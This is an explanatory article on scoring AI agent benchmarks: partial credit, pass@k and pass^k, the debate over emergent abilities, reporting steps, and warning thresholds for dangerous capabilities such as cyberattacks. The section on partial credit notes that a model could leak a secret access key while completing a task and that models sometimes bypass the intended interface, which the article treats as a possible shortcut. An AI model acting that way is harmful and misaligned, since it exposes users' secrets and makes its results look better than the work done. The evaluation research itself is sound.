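partial score = 100 × (sum of all sᵢ) / N

binary score = 100 × (number of tasks with sᵢ = 1) / N

The table shows results from *OSWorld 2.0* with a limit of 500 steps. The last column follows from the other two scores.

| Model | Actions per step | Binary score | Partial score | Average credit on unfinished tasks |
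|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Several | 20.6% | 54.8% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Several | 18.2% | 48.9% | 38% |
| GPT-5.5 | Several | 13.0% | 49.5% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | One | 13.9% | 49.1% | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | One | 8.3% | 41.5% | 36% |
| MiniMax M3 | One | 4.6% | 22.3% | 19% |

Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax M3 differ by only about four completed tasks, but their partial scores show that Sonnet gets nearly twice as far through the work. Partial credit also remains informative on the longest tasks. None of the models in the benchmark's analysis by task length finished a task that takes people more than 163 minutes, though their partial scores on these tasks stayed high.

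A partial score can also hide a difference in completion. When both models can take several actions per step, GPT-5.5 scores 0.6 points higher than Opus 4.7 on partial credit, although Opus finishes about six more tasks, because GPT-5.5 earns more credit from tasks it does not finish. The gap in partial score is too small to support a ranking, and even the difference of six tasks out of 108 could be partly luck. Similarly, letting Opus 4.7 take several actions per step raised its completion rate by more than four points without raising its partial score.

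XLANG Lab concludes that "Extra inference buys partial credit, not completion", but its figures don't support this well. Opus 4.8 uses about six times as many output tokens as GPT-5.5. Its partial score is 5 points higher, but its binary score is nearly 8 points higher, a far larger relative gain. These are also two different models, so the extra tokens may not be the cause. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) compares two of its developers' own models, and the larger one does better on both the binary score (21.2% against 18.5%) and the partial score (53.3% against 48.4%).

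No simple formula converts between partial credit and completion rate. If Opus 4.8 passed each of 27 checkpoints independently with a probability of 54.8%, it would finish about one task in ten million. It actually finishes one in five, because the checkpoints it passes are concentrated in certain tasks.

### At least one success, or success every time

Partial credit measures progress within a single attempt. To measure how dependably a model finishes, evaluators repeat the task and combine the results. Pass@k, as in the forecasts discussed earlier, is the chance of at least one success in k attempts. Pass^k (read as "pass hat k") is the chance that all k succeed. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p,

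pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

For a model that succeeds half the time, four attempts give a pass@4 of 94% and a pass^4 of 6%.

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, in *τ-bench*, which tests models on customer requests to shops and airlines. They argue that pass@k, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, suits the discovery of solutions, as in programming, where tests can identify a working program. Pass^k suits customer service because a company needs the same request to succeed every time. Pass@k can also suit a safety evaluation if an attacker can retry without consequence. A 30% chance of success per attempt becomes an 83% chance of at least one success over five attempts, although an attacker may get fewer attempts if each failure risks detection.

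Yao and colleagues estimate both quantities by counting groups of attempts. If a model succeeds in c of n attempts at a task, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n, then

estimated pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

With 3 successes in 10 attempts, 3 of the 45 possible pairs contain two successes, so the estimated pass^2 is 6.7%. Squaring the observed 30% success rate would give 9%, and squaring overestimates pass^2 on average. Both methods require repeated attempts, but *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) finds that researchers too often report only pass@1 from a single run.

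A large gap between pass@k and pass^k means a model can do some tasks but not consistently. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) connects this gap to its finding that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases. But the gap can also widen when a model becomes more reliable. If a model's success rate on every task rose from 10% to 50%, the gap at k = 4 would widen from 34 to 88 points, even though pass^4 would rise from about 0% to 6%.

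*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) notes that pass@k neither predicts nor limits a model's performance after more training, even though developers may use the gap between pass@1 and pass@k as a reason to train the model to repeat its successes.

### How a mix of easy and hard problems changes the curve

The two formulas apply to one task at a time. Two benchmarks can have the same average success rate and respond very differently to repeated attempts:

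| Attempts (k) | Every task at 50%: pass@k | Every task at 50%: pass^k | Half at 90%, half at 10%: pass@k | Half at 90%, half at 10%: pass^k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 94% | 6% | 67% | 33% |
| 20 | 100% | 0% | 94% | 6% |

The mixture moves both scores towards the average, because extra attempts add little on easy tasks and often fail on hard ones. The same arithmetic applies if all attempts at a task share a condition that affects their success. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) gives a shared prompt template and stored data as examples, and recommends checking for such effects before treating attempts as independent.

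In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran each model 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or processing a refund. The open model Qwen3.8-27B had an average success rate of 51.7%. If every task had been equally difficult for it, it would have succeeded at least once on practically all of them (pass@20) and all 20 times on practically none (pass^20). The actual figures were 89.4% and 10.9%, so it failed every time on about 11% of tasks and had mixed results on about 78%. Claude Opus 5 averaged 66.5%, about 15 points higher, but it succeeded in all 20 attempts on 47.5% of tasks, more than four times as many as Qwen3.8-27B.

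Hard problems also determine how fast pass@k approaches 100%. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, studied Pythia models on 128 mathematics problems. On any one problem, the chance that every attempt fails is (1 − p)^k, which shrinks exponentially. The average over all the problems improved much more slowly, following

−log(average pass@k) ≈ a × k^(−b), with a and b positive

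This happens because the easier problems get solved as k grows, leaving only the hardest among the failures. Suppose the success rates p are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average failure rate is then 1/(k + 1), or 10% after 9 attempts and 1% after 99. If every problem had a success rate of 50%, only 0.2% would remain unsolved after 9 attempts. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that a density of problems proportional to p^(b−1) near p = 0 is sufficient for the power law and, under mild conditions, necessary. More very hard problems mean a smaller b. If b is 0.5, cutting the failure rate to a tenth takes about 100 times as many attempts.

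A forecaster can therefore learn more from the success rate on each problem than from the average curve. In tests on synthetic data, fitting the spread of these rates estimated b with about a tenth of the relative error of fitting the average curve directly.

### Problems with partial credit

How much each part of a task counts is a matter of judgement. AISI's average counts all 32 steps equally, whatever their difficulty. Suppose a task has three easy parts and one hard part, and one model completes only the easy parts while another completes only the hard one. With equal weights, they score 75% and 25%. If the hard part is worth 70% of the total and the others 10% each, they score 30% and 70%, and the ranking reverses. XLANG Lab had two people complete each task and check that the weights were balanced. This should catch the worst cases, but it still relies on their opinion of what is balanced.

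Turning partial credit back into a pass or fail requires choosing a cutoff. *Claw-Eval* (2026) counts an attempt as passed if it scores at least 0.75. Moving the cutoff to 0.70 or 0.80 changed the ranking of models by pass^3 only a little (the rank correlation with the original ranking was at least 0.89), but moving it to 0.90 lowered the correlation to 0.74.

Easy early steps raise every model's score. If every model can complete the first ten steps of a 32-step task, a model that averages 12 steps has made only two steps of progress on the part that distinguishes models. Extrapolating a rising average to 32 also assumes that the later steps are no harder than the early ones.

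Some work that earns partial credit is useless until the task is finished. An expense claim with the right receipts and the wrong amount, for example, may have to be redone. Worse, a model may pass most checkpoints while doing damage that none of them covers. In one *OSWorld 2.0* task, a model could publish a software project as instructed but leak a secret access key in the process. XLANG Lab checks for such side effects separately on some tasks. Li and colleagues instead fail any attempt that makes an unwanted change to the company's records, such as altering the wrong customer's order.

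A list of steps can also penalise a model for finding another valid route. Checking only the final state avoids much of this problem, but the evaluator still has to anticipate every acceptable result. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma et al., 2026) examined 150 attempts that five earlier benchmarks had marked as failures, and judged 15.3% of these verdicts wrong, either because the model had succeeded or because the task was broken. On the original OSWorld, the checks had missed a valid solution in 14% of the sampled failures. The audit did not cover attempts marked as successes, so it does not estimate how often benchmarks mark failed attempts as successes.

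That error occurs when a check accepts a result that does not meet the request. In XLANG Lab's example, a task asks for the shortest walking route. If the evaluator checks only the places along the way, a driving route also earns credit. It is not always clear whether a model has used a valid alternative or a shortcut. In about a third of the tasks XLANG Lab reviewed for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, the models bypassed the interface a person would use, for instance by extracting data directly from the browser.

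Faulty checks lower a completion rate more than they lower partial credit. Suppose a task has 27 checkpoints, and each wrongly rejects a correct result 1% of the time, independently of the others. A perfect solution would lose 1% of its partial credit on average but would fail the completion test 24% of the time.

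## Which metrics should an evaluation report?

An evaluation should report up to three kinds of score, because no single metric is enough for every purpose. An outcome score, such as exact match or completion rate, records whether the model did the task. A graded score, such as edit distance or partial credit, measures partial progress when the model falls short. A likelihood-based score, such as the loss on the correct answer, may help forecast performance. Graded and likelihood-based scores can both improve without the model becoming more useful, so they cannot replace the outcome score.

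### Where the two sides agree

In his blog post, Wei argues for exact match on practical grounds. Someone who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 is closer than −2.591, but it is still wrong, and any rule for how much credit it deserves would be arbitrary. He adds that researchers work to raise benchmark scores, so a benchmark should reward what people want from a model. This argument is stronger for arithmetic than for tasks such as translation, where a text with one clumsy word is nearly as useful as a perfect one.

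In a 2023 post, Wei accepted that a smooth metric matters if it can predict the outcome score, but said he had seen no substantial evidence that any could. Since then, forecasts that use the loss to predict accuracy have come within a few percentage points of larger models' results on some benchmarks and failed badly on others.

He also points to tasks on which scores fall over several model sizes and then rise steeply, and he doubts that another metric would make these curves smooth or predictable. The metric explanation does not easily account for the initial fall. In the derivation by Schaeffer and colleagues, a lower error rate always means a higher exact match score, so a steadily falling error rate cannot produce a dip in the score.

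Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, argues in *Emergent abilities and grokking* that emergence can depend on the metric and still be real. He compares a model to an athlete learning to jump a one-metre hurdle. Suppose the athlete's average jump rises by 10 cm a month, from 80 cm to 120 cm, and individual jumps have a standard deviation of 5 cm. The chance of clearing the hurdle then goes from practically zero to 2%, 50%, 98% and practically 100%. The average height rises steadily, but the chance of success rises sharply because each jump either clears the hurdle or doesn't. Many reasoning tasks are similar, because one wrong step can ruin the whole answer.

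Anyone who tracked how high the athlete jumped could have predicted the success. For many real tasks, though, people may not know which simpler skills to track until a model has done the task. Barak concludes that even a precise forecast of a model's loss may not reveal which new tasks the model will solve.

Even the loss can drop without warning. Barak and others trained networks to compute parity, which is whether a set of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. Error and loss both dropped abruptly, while the network's weights on the relevant bits changed more gradually. In that experiment, neither an outcome score nor a likelihood-based one could show the gradual change inside the network.

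Schaeffer and colleagues recommend that evaluators choose the task and the metric separately, work out how the metric transforms the per-token error rate, and use enough questions to measure low scores. They also ask for proper controls on claims about large models' abilities, and for public models and outputs so that others can check the results. They do not ask evaluators to abandon exact match.

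Researchers in this debate all accept that the same outputs can jump under one score and improve gradually under another, and none of them considers exact match a mistake in itself. They disagree about whether a jump that appears only under an outcome score, such as exact match, casts doubt on emergence. An evaluator can report both scores without resolving that disagreement.

### A reporting procedure

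These recommendations lead to seven steps:

1. Choose the outcome score from the use. If the user needs the whole answer to be right, report exact match or full completion. Add pass@k if the user can check and retry, or pass^k if the model has to succeed every time.
2. Name the underlying quantity, such as the error rate per digit or the loss per token, and state how the score responds to it.
3. Choose a graded score before seeing any results, including the weight of each part and the treatment of missing or extra output.
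4. Test enough questions to detect the lowest success rate that would matter. For a success rate of p, it takes about 3/p questions to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.
5. Test several model sizes, spaced by equal factors, and add sizes around any apparent jump. Train several seeds at those sizes if the budget allows, and otherwise state that each point is a single run.
6. Give confidence intervals, and plot the results against scale on both a logarithmic and a linear axis.
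7. Release the prompts, settings and outputs for every question, so that others can score them differently.

*Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (2026) gives an example of the third step. A language model writes a checklist for each task under rules written by people, and the researchers freeze the list before anyone reads an attempt. They report a pass-or-fail score alongside the share of items satisfied, because a high share can hide one fatal violation. Deciding early also prevents disputes during the final assessment, which *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) describes as much more of a problem than disagreements during the design.

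The choice of vertical axis also matters. Wei suggests plotting the error rate on a logarithmic scale and reports that the curve keeps its shape. This is expected when success rates are low, since error rates of 99.97% and 98.2% look almost identical on such a scale. Plotting the success rate logarithmically clearly separates the same two models, at 0.03% and 1.8%, but cannot show a score of zero.

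A reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological abilities covers several of these steps. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) ask developers to state the number of questions, the scoring method, the uncertainty and the number of runs. They also ask which results would show that a dangerous ability is present or absent, and whether developers registered in advance what would prove their conclusions wrong. The checklist does not include a graded score beside the outcome score, so a developer could satisfy it with exact match as the only score.

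Releasing every output from this kind of test could help someone cause harm. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers withhold sensitive details from the public, give them to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from that body.

### A five-digit addition test

Suppose a company wants a model to add amounts on invoices. It needs the whole sum to be right, so the outcome score is exact match. The underlying quantity is the error rate per digit. An evaluator picks 1,000 pairs of five-digit numbers whose sums also have five digits, so that every target has the same length.

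The graded score is the average number of wrong digits, comparing digits from right to left and counting missing digits as wrong. The evaluator also decides in advance to report the middle three digits separately, because the first and last are easier. If the models' probabilities are available, the evaluator adds the loss on the correct digits. The table shows hypothetical results for four model sizes.

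| Parameters | Exact match (95% interval) | Wrong digits out of 5 | Wrong among the first and last | Wrong among the middle three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0% (0–0.4%) | 3.90 | 1.20 | 2.70 |
| 3 billion | 0.1% (0.02–0.6%) | 2.94 | 0.30 | 2.64 |
| 10 billion | 8% (6.5–9.8%) | 1.78 | 0.13 | 1.65 |
| 30 billion | 59% (56–62%) | 0.49 | 0.04 | 0.45 |

The improvement from 1 to 3 billion parameters comes almost entirely from the first and last digits. On the three middle digits, both models are close to random guessing, which would get 2.7 wrong, while the 10-billion-parameter model gets one more right. This difference isn't visible in the total number of wrong digits, which falls by about one at every step. The total therefore makes progress look steady and the jump in exact match look like an effect of the metric.

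An evaluator who reported only the total would miss this change in the skill that limits exact match. To find out how abrupt the change is, the evaluator could test a model with about 5.5 billion parameters and retrain the next smaller and next larger models with different seeds.

### Reading the two scores together

In the next table, "no jump" covers both gradual improvement and a score that stays flat.

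| Outcome score | Graded score | Likely meaning | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump | No jump | If the graded score rose gradually, smaller models were improving without finishing the task, and the outcome metric may explain the jump | Whether the graded score improved on the parts that limit success or only on easy ones |
| Jump | Jump | The outcome metric alone does not explain the change | More model sizes and seeds; whether the models learned the task or only the answer format |
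| No jump | Jump | The models gained one part of the task while another part still prevents success, or the graded score has a cutoff of its own | Which part changed |
| No jump | No jump | The test found no sudden change in the range of models tested | Whether either score is stuck near its minimum or maximum |

For example, a model that learns when to stop writing could produce the combination in the third row. The fourth row is easy to overinterpret, because a score that stays at zero does not show whether larger models would improve suddenly.

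### Thresholds for dangerous abilities

Developers and governments often tie safety measures to a threshold, a level of ability at which a model could help cause serious harm. Such a threshold may depend on whether a model can complete a task, since an attacker usually needs an attack that works from start to finish. But evaluators who count only completed attacks may learn that a model is dangerous too late to prepare.

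*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, recommends that evaluations capture gradual improvement where possible, for example through milestones. It also explains that developers need an early warning because they cannot test a model constantly during training. They therefore set a safety buffer, measured in months or in effective compute, and choose a test result that indicates that a model is still that far below the threshold.

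The idealised 32-step attack from the previous section shows how a graded score could provide this warning. Suppose the failure rate per step starts at 10% and halves every six months.

| Months | Average steps completed | Full completion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.7 | 3% |
| 6 | 15.3 | 19% |
| 12 | 21.7 | 44% |

An alert set at eight steps would go off at the start, when the model still rarely completes an attack, and would give the developer about a year's warning before the model completed nearly half its attempts. The warning would be shorter if progress sped up, and it might be a false alarm if the later steps were much harder than the early ones.

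*Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues, 2026) used both kinds of score on hacking challenges. The researchers tested ten models on ten virtual computers, each with a hidden "flag" that a model could reach only by taking full control of the computer. In preliminary tests, no model captured any of the flags. The researchers therefore divided each challenge into checkpoints, taken from published solutions, and found that the best model completed 35% of them on average. They call the pass-or-fail result a "low-resolution signal". They also excluded models that cost more than $10 per million output tokens, so their results provide little evidence about the most capable models of 2026.

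Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) uses two levels of warning. The company defines Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. It also sets lower alert thresholds to identify models that may reach a critical level before the next assessment.

For cyberattacks, Google DeepMind used 12 hard challenges that each test a single part of an attack, such as writing an exploit for a known vulnerability. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11, which put it above the alert threshold, compared with 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models. Google DeepMind then tested Gemini 3 Pro on 13 new challenges that simulate whole attacks. The model solved none from start to finish, and the company concluded that it had not reached the critical level.

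This is a sensible design, because success on parts of an attack gives a warning before success on the whole. However, both tests score each challenge only as solved or unsolved, so they do not show how far Gemini 3 Pro got in the 13 simulated attacks. Google DeepMind says it hopes to publish more details of these challenges, and the average number of stages completed would be among the most useful. Thirteen challenges is also a small sample, since a model with a 20% chance of solving each would still fail all of them about 5% of the time.

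The count of 11 also depends on the number of attempts. Google DeepMind made between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge and counted it as solved if at least one succeeded. A model that succeeds in 2% of attempts has an 18% chance of solving a challenge within 10 attempts and a 98% chance within 200. Comparing models is fair only if they had similar numbers of attempts.

For AI research, the same report uses a graded score. Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro on five engineering tasks from the RE-Bench benchmark, scored each result relative to a human-written solution, and gave 95% confidence intervals. Gemini 3 Pro scored about twice as high as the Gemini 2.5 models on two tasks and about the same on the other three. Its combined score remained well below the alert threshold. The critical level is far more demanding. A model reaches it only if it can fully automate the work of any team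 at Google that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost.

### Objections

Outside evaluators often cannot see a closed model's probabilities, but they can report an outcome score and a graded score. The developer can calculate the likelihood-based score and publish it or share it with a safety institute. A missing likelihood-based score may matter less for long tasks, where the loss on a reference solution is a flawed measure of ability.

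A harder objection to answer is that researchers may find a smooth score only after they have seen the jump. Any curve that always rises becomes a straight line after a suitable transformation, so smoothness found in hindsight proves little. Edit distance and the Brier score are less open to this objection than a metric invented to fit one curve, because both existed long before the debate. A score found afterwards should still count only as a hypothesis, which researchers can test by fixing the formula and using it to predict the next model's results.

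Choosing a graded score in advance also requires knowing the parts of the task. Al-Kaswan and colleagues could define checkpoints because people had already solved their challenges and described how. Nobody can define them for a scientific discovery that no one has made, the case Barak describes. A series of easier tasks of the same kind may be the best available substitute, but success on those may not predict success on the hard one.

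Reporting more metrics also makes it more likely that a jump will appear by chance. Schaeffer and colleagues raise this problem, noting that BIG-bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families. Those figures multiply to 88,000 combinations, although their 2023 paper gives roughly one million. Using only each task's preferred metric would leave about 2,200.

The number of combinations searched affects how many apparent jumps could be due to chance. If noise produces an apparent jump in one combination out of 1,000, researchers would expect 88 false jumps among 88,000 combinations, enough to account for all 67 BIG-bench tasks on Wei's list. Among 2,200 combinations, they would expect only about two.

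Evaluators can limit the problem by naming one outcome score and one graded score as their main results before testing, and labelling everything else exploratory. If a jump appears in the exploratory results, they should repeat the test on new questions. They would also have to retrain the model with another seed to find out whether the jump came from an unusually good or bad training run.
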